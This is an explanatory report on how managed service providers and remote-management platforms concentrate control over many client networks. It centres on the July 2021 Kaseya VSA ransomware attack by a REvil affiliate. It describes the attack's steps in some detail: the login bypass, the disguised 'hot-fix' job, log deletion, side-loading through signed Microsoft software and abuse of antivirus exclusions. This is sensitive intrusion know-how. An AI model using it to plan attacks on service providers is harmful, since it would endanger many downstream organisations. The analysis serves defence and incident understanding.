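# Managed service providers and remote-management platforms as single points of control over many client networks

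## How managed service providers control their clients' computers

A managed service provider (MSP) is a company that runs other organisations' computers and networks for a fee, mostly remotely. Typical clients are small and mid-sized organisations such as dental practices, law offices, schools and town councils. Many providers use a remote monitoring and management (RMM) platform, software that lets them monitor, patch and send commands to all their clients' machines from one console. This gives small organisations a level of support they could not afford in-house. But anyone with access to the console, authorised or not, can act as administrator on every client's machines.

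A provider, platform or application is a hub if one console or credential lets someone act inside many client networks. The organisations those networks belong to are the hub's downstream clients, and they may have no contract with the company that wrote the software.

### Why organisations outsource, and what they buy

A law office with twenty computers needs somebody who can restore a failed server, but maybe for only a few hours a month. The *JCDC RMM Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's plan for protecting remote-management software, says managed service providers (MSPs) let small and medium-sized businesses add to their IT capabilities without building them in-house. It cites a 2022 report's estimate that about 90% of such businesses in the United States rely on MSPs. That figure may well combine firms that buy a single service with firms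 that outsource all their IT.

Frontier Economics' *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), which the British government commissioned, uses a four-part definition of a managed service. The service is provided to another organisation; it relies on network and information systems; it consists of continuing support, administration or monitoring of IT; and it involves a connection or other access to the customer's systems. The last condition makes standing access part of the service, which separates an MSP from a laptop retailer or a consultant who only writes a report.

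A technician's morning might begin with the night's alerts, such as a nearly full disk at one client, a failed backup at another, and three laptops that missed their updates. Then clients call because someone has forgotten a password, a new employee needs an account, or a printer has disappeared from the network. The technician takes over the caller's screen remotely, fixes the fault, and moves on to a different company's machine. Kaseya, a Miami company that makes software for MSPs, claimed in a 2026 announcement carried by ITWeb that just one of its products handles more than 6.8 million remote sessions a month.

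### One patch, from console to machine

That product, Datto RMM, is a convenient example because its manuals are public. It has two parts, a web console and a management agent. The console runs in a browser and lets a provider manage what Datto calls "any number of devices for multiple customers". The agent is a small program on each client machine that reports the machine's condition to the console. Datto lists deploying patches, running scripts and opening remote connections among the agent's uses.

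Under Windows' ordinary settings, Microsoft controls the installation of security updates on a computer such as the receptionist's at a dental practice. Datto's *Create a Windows Update policy* explains how a provider takes over those settings on many devices at many sites. A site is usually one client or one office.

Datto's *Patch Management* sets out what happens next:

1. During an audit, the management agent has Windows Update list the patches that the computer needs, and sends the list to the platform.
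2. The platform compares the list with the provider's patch policy, whose filters approve or refuse each patch. One policy can cover all clients, and a policy for a single site can override it.
3. The platform applies any exceptions that a technician has set for this particular computer.
4. The final list goes back to the computer, which downloads and installs the approved patches in the time window that the policy allows, critical security updates first.

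The dental practice gave its consent when it signed the contract, and nobody there decided on this particular update. Someone at the provider may or may not have looked at it. Kaseya's *Datto RMM-Patch Management* explains how technicians approve patches by hand, one policy at a time. *Approval Policy*, from the manuals for a competing platform by SolarWinds MSP (now N-able), describes a standing rule that approves or ignores missing patches according to their severity. A provider might send critical patches out at once and try the rest on test machines. According to Datto's *Security levels*, only technicians with permission to manage global policies can approve software updates, and only those with permission to manage jobs can run a job from an alert.

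The installation then runs with the highest rights on the computer. Datto's *How do I enable SYSTEM access to files or folders?* states that the management agent works at SYSTEM level. SYSTEM is the account Windows uses for its own services, and it controls practically every file, program and setting on the machine. The agent can therefore install software without the receptionist's password, even though she may lack the rights to install a printer driver herself.

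Patching limits a provider to the updates that Windows Update offers, but scripts remove that restriction. Datto calls scripts "components" and advertises that providers can use them to send "arbitrary commands" directly to devices. According to Datto's *Scheduled jobs*, a technician picks the components, the target machines and a time, and the management agent then downloads the package, unpacks it and runs the script. An older Datto manual, *Job scheduler*, adds that the portal triggers this process by notifying the machines that a job is waiting.

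A scheduled job can run under the SYSTEM account with no user involved. A job can be set to ask the user's permission only if it runs as the logged-in user. Quick jobs, used for urgent work, start immediately and always run as LocalSystem, the formal name of the SYSTEM account, according to Datto's *Quick jobs*. If a quick job targets more than one machine, a dialog box shows the number of machines before the technician clicks "Run". The job stays active for machines that are offline. Another setting places a component on every device with the management agent after the device's next audit, so that users can start it themselves. Datto's *User Tasks* notes that these tasks also run as system.

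The same channel can install an accounting program or encrypt every file on the disk. The controls in these manuals govern who may run a script and which machines it runs on, but they do not check whether the script is good for the client.

Security software may not stop an attacker either, because the management agent is a legitimate program doing what it normally does. CISA says remote-access software appeals to attackers partly because it does not always trigger security tools and may let them bypass firewall rules. Huntress, a security company, claims that abuse of RMM software played a part in 45% of incidents involving endpoints (users' computers and servers) in the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Huntress Managed ESPM discovers remote access tools across Windows endpoints*. Attackers often install their own copy of a legitimate remote tool on a single victim's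 computer, and the 45% figure does not separate these cases from those in which they capture a provider's console.

### Where the record sits

The provider's console holds the fullest record of a command. Datto's *Activity Log* describes a record of logins, patches, jobs and their output, remote sessions with the technician's name, and file transfers with the name and size of each file. Datto keeps this record for 180 days. Only console administrators can view user activity, the part that shows who did what.

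The client's own machine holds less information. On Windows 10, the update history may omit patches that the platform installed, although the separate list of removable updates includes them. The management agent also logs its own events in text files, which Datto's *Agent log files* describes as material for troubleshooting. A client that wants to know who ordered a change must therefore ask its provider. If an intruder ordered it, the provider will be looking for the answer in the same console the intruder used. If the intrusion goes unnoticed for seven months, the earliest entries will be gone unless the provider has copied them elsewhere through the platform's programming interface.

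### Maker, provider, client

CISA draws the industry as a stack, with RMM software at the top, followed by security providers and MSPs, then small and medium-sized businesses, and finally their employees and machines. Three parties are enough to describe who has control: the software maker, the provider and the client.

The platform's maker also has control over client machines, which is easy to overlook because it seldom deals with the clients. It writes the agent that runs as SYSTEM on every client machine, and it can change that agent. Datto's agent checks for updates every two hours. Datto usually issues updates with major releases and sends out critical ones in between. Its support staff can also work inside a provider's account through Support Access. The activity log lists their actions under the provider's username, with the Datto employee's email address in the details.

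The provider decides which machines receive which commands and which of its technicians may issue them. The client owns the machines but has the least day-to-day control over them. It can end the contract and have the management agent removed. The client's staff may find a privacy mode in the agent's menu, which governs remote connections to their computer. A client that hired the provider because it lacked IT staff has nobody to check the provider's scripts.

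Some clients also pay a managed detection and response (MDR) provider, a company that watches their systems for intrusions and may isolate a machine or disable an account. The MDR provider is then another point of control alongside the MSP, with its own access rights.

### Access through the cloud

A small business now keeps much of its important data, including mail, documents and user accounts, in a service such as Microsoft 365 rather than on its own machines. Each customer organisation has a separate area of the service, called a tenant. A management agent on a laptop does not give the provider administrator rights in the tenant. The provider needs permissions in the tenant itself, which it commonly gets in one of two ways.

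A provider can control a client's tenant through delegated roles. An administrator at the client agrees to let certain provider accounts hold administrative roles in the tenant. A technician who signs in once with one of these accounts can then open the tenant of any client that has granted it a role. Depending on the role, the technician can reset passwords, create users or change security settings.

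The other way is to authorise a program. A backup service, for instance, has to read every mailbox it copies and write to the mailboxes it restores. The client's administrator approves those permissions once, and the program then signs in with an application credential, a secret that belongs to the program rather than to a person. Nobody is present at the sign-in to answer a prompt on a phone. Anyone who copies the secret may be able to use the same permissions elsewhere. Kaseya says in the announcement in ITWeb that its backup product Datto SaaS Protection covers more than 18 million Microsoft 365 users, which gives some idea of how far one company's applications can extend into other organisations' tenants.

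Cloud access differs from a management agent in ways that matter after a break-in. Commands take effect on the cloud company's servers, whether or not the client's computers are switched on. The client grants the rights, which can be much narrower than SYSTEM, and can revoke them from inside its own tenant. But wiping every laptop in the office doesn't remove an intruder who came in through a delegated role. Cloud permissions can sometimes also give access to the computers themselves, because a Windows machine can take its updates from Microsoft's Intune service, which administrators run from the tenant.

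### Who runs the console's server

Datto hosts the Datto RMM console in its own cloud. With VSA, Kaseya's older platform, either Kaseya hosts the console or the provider installs it on its own server. The console may look much the same to a technician in both cases, but whoever hosts it is responsible for defending it.

A provider that hosts its own console must secure the server and install the maker's fixes promptly, but some providers will be late. The server usually has to accept connections from the internet because the management agents reporting to it are in clients' offices and employees' homes. Attackers must find and enter the servers one by one, but a method that works on one will work on every other server with the same flaw, as happened with VSA in July 2021.

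When the console runs in the maker's cloud, the maker can fix a flaw for all providers at once, and small providers no longer have to rely on their own skill to run an exposed server. But the providers then share a point of failure. A stolen password still opens only one provider's account, while a flaw in the separation between accounts, or a credential stolen from the maker's staff, could open many.

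### How far one login reaches

A simple multiplication gives the size of a hub:

machines reached = providers × clients per provider × machines per client

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume a provider with 50 clients, each with 20 machines, and a technician whose account covers ten of those clients.

| What the intruder controls | Providers | Clients per provider | Machines per client | Machines reached |
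|---|---|---|---|---|
| One technician's account | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| One provider's console | 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| One vendor's cloud, serving 5,000 providers | 5,000 | 50 | 20 | 5,000,000 |

The assumption of 1,000 machines per provider is plausible. Kaseya claims, also in ITWeb, more than 17 million managed endpoints and more than 40,000 customers, or roughly 425 endpoints per customer. Those customers include ordinary businesses that manage only their own machines, so the average for MSPs alone could well be higher.

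The figures in the table are upper limits. Some machines will be offline, and some technicians may not run scripts at all. An intruder in the vendor's cloud could reach five million machines only by getting past whatever separates one provider's account from another. Within a single provider's account, though, little separates one client from the next, and sending a job to 1,000 machines takes about as much effort as sending it to one. According to Datto, a technician who targets a job with one of its ready-made device filters must switch off a button labelled "All Sites" to restrict the job to particular clients.

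Clients may be no safer on their own, since a dental practice without a provider might go a year without patching anything. But sharing a provider means that many clients can be hit at once. Suppose 50 clients look after themselves, and each has a 2% chance of a serious break-in per year. On average, one of them suffers a break-in each year. Now suppose they share a provider that has the same 2% chance, and that a break-in there hits all 50. The average is still one client per year, but the break-ins come together, on average once every 50 years, and all 50 clients then wait for the same few technicians. The provider lowers the average loss only if it is less likely to suffer a break-in than its clients would have been, and even then one break-in can still hit all of them.

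### The size of the industry

The best count of MSPs is for the United Kingdom, where Frontier Economics identified 12,867 active firms in March 2025, with 343,762 people in MSP-related work and an estimated £51 billion in annual revenue. The UK government's *research on managed service providers* reported 11,492 firms a year earlier, but most of the apparent growth reflects better data collection. Frontier Economics put the number of genuinely new companies at 239.

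The ten largest providers take 45% of revenue, and 321 large firms together take 86%. These shares probably overstate the concentration, since Frontier Economics had revenue data for only 12% of the companies and small firms are often exempt from publishing their turnover. Staff numbers, which cover 87% of the companies, are less concentrated. The top ten employ over 80,200 people, a little under a quarter of the total. Revenue is also a poor guide to how many organisations a provider can access, since one with a dozen employees earns very little compared with the top ten but may still hold administrator rights in 50 organisations.

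Outside Britain, the available figures are mostly vendors' own claims. Kaseya puts the number of MSPs worldwide at more than 150,000. If that is right, about one in twelve is active in Britain, which is believable. Kaseya's figure of 17 million endpoints is the largest among the companies discussed here, but it does not mean that 17 million machines sit behind one login, since the company sells two separate RMM platforms, VSA and Datto RMM. Huntress claims to protect over 6 million endpoints, according to Help Net Security. Neither company's endpoint count comes with an independent audit, and the same machine can appear in both.

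### Why control concentrates

Providers commonly charge a fixed monthly fee for each machine or user, and their largest cost is technicians' pay, so profit depends on how many machines one technician can look after. In research by the analyst firm Omdia, which Kaseya quotes in ITWeb to promote its products, MSPs using three of Kaseya's products together reported managing 27% more endpoints per technician. With that gain, a hypothetical provider that has 3,000 machines and one technician for every 300 would need eight technicians instead of ten.

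This efficiency gain also means that each remaining technician's account controls more machines. Providers achieve the gain by putting all clients on one platform, giving them the same settings and replacing visits with scripts. Each of those steps makes it easier for a single command to work on every client's machines. A provider could keep its clients on separate consoles with separate passwords, but it would lose much of the saving that made the business profitable. AI features, which vendors now sell on the promise of more machines per technician, also have this effect.

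Tool makers have also been merging. In 2018 Kaseya bought IT Glue, where providers keep their notes on clients' systems, and the backup companies Unitrends and Spanning. In 2022 it bought its competitor Datto for $6.2 billion. In 2024 it began selling remote management, security and backup as a single monthly subscription per endpoint. Analysys Mason's *N-able’s cyber resilience strategy shows the direction of IT management platforms* (2026) describes a similar shift in the wider market, from separate tools to integrated platforms that MSPs can package and scale.

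The bundle gives a provider fewer invoices and fewer screens, but one company's software may then hold both administrator rights over a client's machines and the backups the client would need if someone misused those rights.

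## The Kaseya VSA ransomware attack of July 2021

On 16 August 2019, criminals attacked 22 small towns in Texas with ransomware. They had broken into TSM Consulting Services, a Texas firm that provided technology to local governments, and used screen-sharing and remote-administration software to take over its clients' networks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack*. Town staff could not take payments or look up birth and death certificates, according to CCDCOE's *Texas Municipality ransomware attack (2019)*. Governor Greg Abbott declared a disaster, and officials worked from an underground centre that Texas normally uses for hurricanes and floods. The criminals demanded a combined $2.5 million, and The Next Web (2019) found no sign a week later that anyone had paid. By 20 August, more than a quarter of the towns had moved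 from assessing the damage to repairing it, according to a state update relayed in Dissent's (2019) *Texas DIR issues update on coordinated ransomware attack on multiple government agencies*.

Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) notes that investigators later attributed the Texas attack to REvil. REvil's developers supplied the ransomware, and partner groups called affiliates carried out the break-ins. In July 2021 one affiliate attacked far more organisations in a similar way, through VSA, the Kaseya platform that many providers ran on their own servers.

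### Seven flaws in VSA

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer group that looks for security flaws and reports them to whoever can fix them. Gevers (2021) explains in *Kaseya Case Update 2* that DIVD was examining system administration tools in early 2021 because more and more of the products that protect networks were showing structural weaknesses. According to DIVD, the researcher Wietse Boonstra found six flaws in VSA on 23 March, and the list soon grew to seven. An internet scan then found more than 2,000 providers whose VSA servers anyone could contact.

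DIVD reported the vulnerabilities to Kaseya on 6 April and kept the details from the providers. Breedijk (2021), in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure*, defends this choice by comparing the situation to a car that anyone can open and start by kicking the bumper in the right place. A warning to every owner would soon reach thieves, even if it mentioned only a problem with the bumper. Because DIVD withheld the details, some 2,000 providers went on running servers without knowing they were exposed. With a warning, a provider could have taken its console off the public internet for a few weeks. But a secret shared with 2,000 companies was very unlikely to last until July, and criminals who learned it in April would have found Kaseya's hosted service unprotected too.

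| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | DIVD reports the flaws to Kaseya |
| 10 April | Kaseya's first patch closes one of them |
| 8 May | A second patch closes three more |
| 4 June | DIVD gives Kaseya a list of the VSA servers it has found online |
| 26 June | Kaseya closes two more on its hosted service |
| 2 July | The attack |
| 7 July | Kaseya's planned date for giving the June fixes to providers with their own servers |

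The last date comes from CRN's *Kaseya Was Warned In April Of Vulnerability Exploited By REvil Gang*. The seventh flaw, which allowed two-factor authentication to be bypassed, was still unpatched at the time of the attack.

The attackers used one of the two flaws that Kaseya fixed on its hosted service on 26 June, a credential leak combined with a mistake in the login logic. That fix had taken Kaseya 81 days. The attackers struck six days after it and five days before its planned release to everyone else. Kaseya also updated its hosted servers first during the July recovery, explaining that it controlled every aspect of them. That is a sensible way to test a patch, but it left the providers' own servers exposed for longer.

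DIVD's volunteers thought well of Kaseya's response but judged its product more harshly. Gevers describes a company that asked the right questions, shared draft patches for checking and lost to REvil only "in the final sprint". Sterk (2022), in *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case*, blames the attack on a serious design flaw in how the VSA client proved its identity to the server, and adds that the software carried a lot of technical debt, meaning old shortcuts that nobody had fixed. Former employees said after the attack that they had raised concerns about the company's security practices between 2017 and 2020. Kaseya may well have handled DIVD's report properly in 2021 after neglecting the code for years.

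Releasing the fix earlier would not have protected everyone. On the day of the attack, two of the providers hit told the security company Huntress that they were running VSA one patch behind (Huntress, 2021, running log).

### Two hours on a holiday Friday

The attackers chose 2 July, the Friday before the American Independence Day weekend, when many offices had emptied. The credential leak was a zero-day, meaning that attackers used it before providers had a fix.

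Every VSA server had a web page for downloading the installer for new management agents. The page logged in any visitor who submitted an existing agent's identifier without a password, according to Huntress' *The Hunt to Find Origins of Kaseya's VSA Mass Ransomware Incident*. The attackers also bypassed two-factor authentication, because they never went through the login that required it. One of the two providers in Huntress' log had enabled two-factor authentication for every account.

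Once logged in, the attackers uploaded two files to the server. One contained the encoded ransomware. The other was named as a screenshot but was a program that ended other users' sessions and deleted the web server's logs. The attackers then exploited another weakness to make the server run their commands. Breedijk counts two flaws in the attack and says DIVD had reported only one of them. Fixing the login would probably still have stopped the attack, since the later steps needed a logged-in session.

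The attackers' commands created a job called "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix", which would have looked like routine maintenance to anyone who saw it in the console. Each server calculated the number of seconds until 12:30 p.m. New York time and had the machines it managed wait that long. In one case the wait was about 94 minutes. Huntress found the calculation in databases that affected providers shared with it. Sophos had at first thought the differing delays were random.

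Cisco's research arm, Talos (2021), saw the first command on a client machine shortly after 10:30 that morning. The servers started the encryption within the same second at 12:30, according to ITPro Today's *Attacks on Kaseya Servers Led to Ransomware in Less Than 2 Hours*. Some preparation may have begun earlier, since Huntress found a suspicious job on one server from just after 1:00 a.m. Either way, the long delay before encryption gave the attackers time to take over many servers before the first victim could warn the others.

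Administrators who tried to intervene were locked out. Huntress saw signs that the attackers had disabled VSA administrator accounts moments before the encryption, and Kaseya gave this as the reason to switch servers off at once in its first public warning. A provider that noticed strange activity at 12:25 might have had no working login to cancel the job.

### Why the machines obeyed

Each management agent ran the job with its usual administrator rights because the job came through the normal channel from the server that controlled the agent. The attackers needed no password for any client's network.

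On each machine, the management agent saved the encoded file in its working folder. It then ran the attackers' script, which tried to switch off most of the protections in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. The script decoded the file into a program and started it with the agent's rights. That program unpacked an outdated but genuine piece of Microsoft's antivirus software, along with a malicious component named like one that the software normally loads. The Microsoft software loaded the malicious component, so the disk was encrypted by a program with a valid Microsoft signature.

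Other antivirus products might have stopped the file as soon as it landed, but Kaseya required its customers to exclude the management agent's program and working folders from scanning. Such exclusions keep antivirus programs from blocking patches, since a management agent writes and runs new files all day, as malware would. But the exclusions applied to any file in those folders, whoever sent it, so the attackers could put a program on every client's machine without it being scanned.

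Sophos reports that a number of antivirus products detected the ransomware despite the folder exclusion, and that its own protection against mass encryption works in every folder on the disk. Sophos sells that protection, so its account deserves some caution, but the reasoning is sound because the ransomware started in an excluded folder and had to damage files elsewhere.

Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had altered VSA's code, and that the attackers used the product's standard functions to deliver the ransomware. Early reports of a malicious update had suggested that Kaseya sent out compromised software, as SolarWinds did in 2020 after intruders planted code in its update. Because the VSA management agent was authentic, a client could not have protected itself by verifying it.

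### Counting the victims

Estimates of the number of victims changed for several days. By mid-afternoon on 2 July, Huntress knew of at least eight affected providers. Three of them were Huntress customers, and about 200 of their client businesses had been encrypted. That evening Kaseya estimated that fewer than 40 of its customers worldwide were affected, according to its *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021), a page it updated for a month. In a press release of 5 July, Kaseya (2021) put the number at about 50. The Record's *Kaseya* later reported just under 60. Huntress' *Recap*, published after the decryption key appeared, gives a higher range for the number of client businesses affected.

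| Count | Direct customers of Kaseya | Downstream businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress, afternoon of 2 July | at least 8 providers | about 200, at three of them |
| Kaseya, evening of 2 July | fewer than 40 | no figure |
| Huntress, in the following days | about 30 providers | well over 1,000 |
| Kaseya, press release of 5 July | about 50 | 800 to 1,500 |
| Kaseya, evening of 5 July | fewer than 60 | fewer than 1,500 |
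| Huntress, after the key appeared | 50 to 60 providers | 1,500 to 2,000 |

The estimates differ mostly because of who was counting and when. Kaseya knew which of its own customers had reported trouble, but it had no contract with their clients, such as dentists and accountants, and had to learn about them from the providers. Jake Williams of the security company BreachQuest told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that he did not see how Kaseya could know the number of victims, and that the true figure could not be as low as Kaseya claimed. He offered no count of his own. Huntress mainly heard from providers that asked it for help or shared their logs, so it could have missed others. Kaseya and Huntress agree closely on the number of providers, and their ranges for client businesses meet at 1,500, so "about 1,500" is a fair summary if it allows for a few hundred more.

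Dividing 1,500 businesses by 60 customers gives 25 each, but this understates a provider's reach, because some of Kaseya's customers were ordinary companies that managed only their own machines. Channel Futures reports that about 35 of the first 50 were providers:

- 800 businesses ÷ 35 providers ≈ 23 clients per provider
- 1,500 businesses ÷ 35 providers ≈ 43 clients per provider

If the same 70% share holds for 60 customers, 42 of them were providers, averaging about 36 clients each based on the upper client count. The three providers in Huntress' first report averaged about 67 clients each.

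Kaseya said its customers managed between 800,000 and one million small businesses, and Huntress put the number of providers among those customers at about 17,000. That works out to an average of 47 to 59 clients per provider, somewhat more than the number of victims per provider in the attack. The affected providers may have been smaller than average, or some of their clients may have escaped because their machines were off. Kaseya may also have undercounted the victims, as Williams suspected.

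REvil's claim on its website that it had infected more than a million systems is hard to reconcile with the size of the businesses affected. Kaseya described the typical client as a firm with fewer than 30 employees. At one machine per employee, 1,500 such firms would have fewer than 45,000 machines. Larger victims would raise the total, but hardly to a million. In an earlier attack through an outdated VSA plugin, criminals encrypted all 2,000 computers that one provider managed, according to ChannelPro Network. Sixty providers of that size would manage only 120,000 computers.

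REvil also had a reason to exaggerate the number of infected machines, because it was trying to sell a single decryption key for all of them. Its ransomware normally sends statistics back to the group, but Cisco Talos found that the attackers had switched this off. They could have read the number of managed machines from the servers they entered, but some of those machines might have been offline or protected.

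### The hosted service

The attackers controlled several dozen separate VSA consoles, but not Kaseya's cloud. Every confirmed victim ran VSA on its own server. Kaseya said it had found no sign of a break-in among customers of its hosted service, and the servers Huntress examined were all run by providers or other customers.

On the evening of the attack, Kaseya's chief executive, Fred Voccola, wrote that hosted customers "were never at-risk". DIVD's timeline contradicts this unless he meant only that day. Kaseya did not fix the credential leak on its hosted service until 26 June, so that service also had the flaw for at least the eleven weeks after DIVD reported it. Kaseya and DIVD did good work on the fix, but it was luck that it came six days before the attack. If the attackers had been ready a week earlier, the same technique might have worked on Kaseya's own servers.

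Kaseya also shut down its hosted service as a precaution, so providers that paid Kaseya to run the console lost access to it. Kaseya first promised to restore service within 24 to 48 hours, then moved the date to 5 July and again to 6 July, when a fault during the restart stopped the work. It finished restoring the service at 3:30 in the morning on 12 July, nine and a half days after the shutdown. In the meantime, providers could not use VSA to patch or monitor their clients' machines, and CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* advised clients to go back to installing patches by hand.

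### What the shutdown achieved

Kaseya says it learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. on 2 July and cut off access to the software within an hour. At 4 p.m. it publicly told customers with their own servers to switch them off immediately, and it also emailed and phoned them.

DIVD's volunteers already knew how to recognise a VSA server from outside, and their scans picked up a customer number that Kaseya could match with a name and telephone number. They scanned the internet repeatedly and passed on the addresses of servers that were still running. In 48 hours the number of reachable servers fell from over 2,200 to under 140, and in the Netherlands it fell to zero.

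Kaseya's press release claimed that this rapid response had saved thousands of businesses. Huntress disputes that it reduced the number of compromised providers, because the attackers had set off the encryption at 12:30 and any shutdown order after that came too late. The order of events supports Huntress on the main point, since Kaseya had not yet received its first warning when the encryption began.

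Switching off servers still had some value after 12:30. Kaseya reported one new victim on 3 July, a customer that had left its server running. A VSA server can also hold jobs for machines that are offline, as many laptops probably were over the holiday weekend. Huntress worried that some servers had been shut down with the malicious job still waiting and would encrypt more machines when turned back on. Kaseya deleted all waiting jobs on its hosted servers and gave other customers a tool to do the same before they restarted. Some providers did find remnants of the attackers' job when they restarted their servers, according to informal reports to Huntress. The shutdown probably saved machines at providers that had already lost others, but there is little evidence for the claim that it rescued thousands of businesses.

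Huntress also used its own access to clients' machines, many of which ran its small monitoring program. Before 6:30 that evening, it sent a harmless text file to every machine that was in contact. The file had the name the ransomware program would use and was placed in the same folder, to get in its way. Huntress called this a vaccine. It knew the file would not work if REvil changed the name or a provider had moved the folder, and that somebody might mistake it for the real ransomware. Most of the damage had been done six hours earlier, and Huntress does not say how many machines the file saved. In one evening, the company had changed thousands of other organisations' computers without asking each organisation first, using the same kind of central access as the attackers.

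Other criminals took advantage of the confusion by sending emails that looked like updates from Kaseya. By 8 July the company had stopped putting links or attachments in its own messages. On 11 July it released the patch for providers' servers, four days later than it had planned before the attack. Huntress had reconstructed the attack, and found that its reconstruction no longer worked against the patch.

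### Closed shops and ransom demands

The best-known victim was Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Visma, a Norwegian software company that managed some of Coop's systems, was among the first companies reported as affected. Coop closed its 800 shops, including some in villages with no other food shop, for almost a week. It paid no ransom and rebuilt its systems from scratch. Cybersecurity Dive also lists schools in New Zealand, a town in Maryland, and medical offices among the affected organisations.

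Most victims received a demand for $45,000, which would double after a week. That was less than a third of the average ransom payment in 2020, which the House Oversight Committee (2021) put at $154,108. The amounts varied by victim, and both Sophos and Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had looked through the servers' data to see how large each client was. On Sunday 4 July the group also offered to sell a universal decryptor, a single program that would unlock every machine, for $70 million in Bitcoin.

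If all 1,500 ordinary victims had each paid $45,000 on time, REvil would have earned $67.5 million, close to its bulk price of $70 million. This may be a coincidence, but the bulk price fits Kaseya's count of victims better than REvil's count of a million machines, which would make it only $70 per machine.

Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, judged the technical side of REvil's attack professional but the collection of ransoms poorly designed, perhaps because the attackers had planned it at short notice. REvil's payment site was offline when the firm wrote. Automation let the attackers encrypt data at 1,500 businesses in a second, but ransom negotiations usually need a person to reply to messages and argue over price. On 13 July, REvil's websites disappeared, which left any victim that still wanted to pay with nobody to negotiate with.

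The attackers also gave up some of their usual leverage. Ransomware groups often copy a victim's files before encrypting them and threaten to publish them, which puts pressure even on a victim with good backups. Neither Sophos nor Cisco Talos saw any sign of data theft here. Attackers also commonly delete shadow copies, the snapshots of earlier files that Windows keeps on the disk, but this ransomware did not. Such deletions set off many security products, according to Sophos, and copying data out of 1,500 businesses would have taken time, so the attackers probably chose speed and stealth over pressure. A client with an intact backup could restore its files without paying, but it still had to wait for the provider's technicians to do the work.

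### The decryption key and the FBI

On 22 July, Kaseya announced that it had obtained a universal decryptor from a "third party" the day before. Emsisoft, a security company that helps ransomware victims, confirmed that the decryptor worked. A few days later, Kaseya reported that the tool had unlocked every fully encrypted file, and denied paying for it, either directly or through anyone else.

The key came too late for some victims, which Huntress noted had already paid the ransom or restored their data by hand. A Kaseya spokesperson could not say how many of the company's 54 directly infected customers had been able to use the key, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*.

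In September The Washington Post named the third party as the FBI. According to CRN's summary of the report, *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*, the bureau had secretly got the key from REvil's servers and held it for almost three weeks. If it held the key for that long before 21 July, it must have had it within a day or two of the attack. The FBI was planning an operation against REvil, and victims suddenly recovering their files would have shown the group that somebody was inside its systems.

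The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, defended the delay before a Senate committee. MSSP Alert quotes him as saying that agencies made such decisions together and that the key needed "testing and validating". An untested decryptor can permanently damage files. There was also a case for waiting because REvil had many other victims and would go on to find more. Shutting it down might have prevented more harm than an early key would have repaired. Officials had also judged the damage less severe than they first feared, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*.

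However, the same report cites analysts' estimates that releasing the key earlier could have saved the victims millions of dollars in recovery costs. The planned operation never took place, because REvil went offline on 13 July before the FBI could act. The bureau then kept the key for another eight days. By that point it had much less of an operation to protect, although it could not know whether the group would return, as it later did. The argument that the key needed testing looks even weaker, because Emsisoft had confirmed that it worked by the day after Kaseya received it, though the FBI's own tests may have sped this up. Members of Congress wrote to Wray on 29 September, and ITPro's *US wants answers over FBI delay in helping Kaseya ransomware victims* reports that they demanded a full account of the bureau's strategy.

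The FBI had gone after REvil's servers following the group's earlier attack on the meat company JBS, according to Packet Storm, so the existence of the key had little to do with anyone's plans for Kaseya. If the affiliate had used a different group's ransomware, the victims would probably have had no key.

### Prosecutions

Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, on 8 October 2021, and Poland extradited him to the United States in March 2022. In May 2024 a US court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison for his part in more than 2,500 ransomware attacks with ransom demands totaling over $700 million. The court also ordered him to pay more than $16 million in restitution. That averages about $6,400 per attack, far less than the ransom that most of Kaseya's downstream victims faced.

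In November 2021 American prosecutors also announced charges against Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian. They accused him of attacks on businesses and government bodies in Texas, and said they had seized over $6 million in ransomware proceeds. Polyanin was still at large in 2024, when the FBI believed he was in Russia.

In January 2022, Russia used information from the United States to arrest 14 people suspected of developing or running REvil. Russian courts later sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years, and released four others who had already served their sentences in custody. The cases were mainly about stolen bank card data, and charges over attacks on foreign companies did not advance, so it appears that nobody in Russia has gone to prison for the Kaseya attack.

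### Why the attackers reached so few servers

The attack affected 50 or 60 of Kaseya's customers. DIVD counted about 2,200 VSA servers that attackers could reach over the internet, and the flaw affected every version that customers ran themselves, according to its case file, *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn, 2021). The attackers therefore used fewer than 3% of the servers open to them. This is a better measure than Kaseya's comparison with its total of more than 35,000 customers, which gives less than 0.2%, because many of those 35,000 did not run their own VSA server and some did not use VSA at all.

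Kaseya's first patch, on 10 April, may have helped a little. It closed one of the seven flaws DIVD had found, which Sterk writes would have let REvil carry out the attack even more efficiently. This does not explain why the method REvil did use reached only about 60 customers.

Huntress examined how the attackers obtained the agent identifier they needed for the login page. Each management agent has its own identifier, a random string of 15 characters. The attackers gave a valid one at the first attempt on every server whose logs Huntress saw, so they were not guessing. Anyone could download the agent installer, so the attackers may have registered a fake machine with each server and received a new identifier. On one server, Huntress found that a new machine had registered at about 1 a.m. on 2 July and was later deleted. But this method should have worked on almost every server, which makes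 the small number of victims harder to explain.

Alternatively, the attackers may have broken into one managed machine at each provider and copied the identifier from there. That would have been slow, which would explain the low number, but Huntress found no evidence of it. The identifiers could also have come from another flaw or an old data leak. Huntress also suggested that the group may have limited the attack on purpose. Two months earlier, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had drawn heavy government attention to the criminals behind it.

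If the attackers only had to register a fake machine, the remaining 2,100 or so servers were open to attack all morning, and their owners escaped by luck. If the attackers first needed a foothold at each provider, that requirement was a real obstacle to reaching those servers.

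## Espionage through service providers in Operation Cloud Hopper

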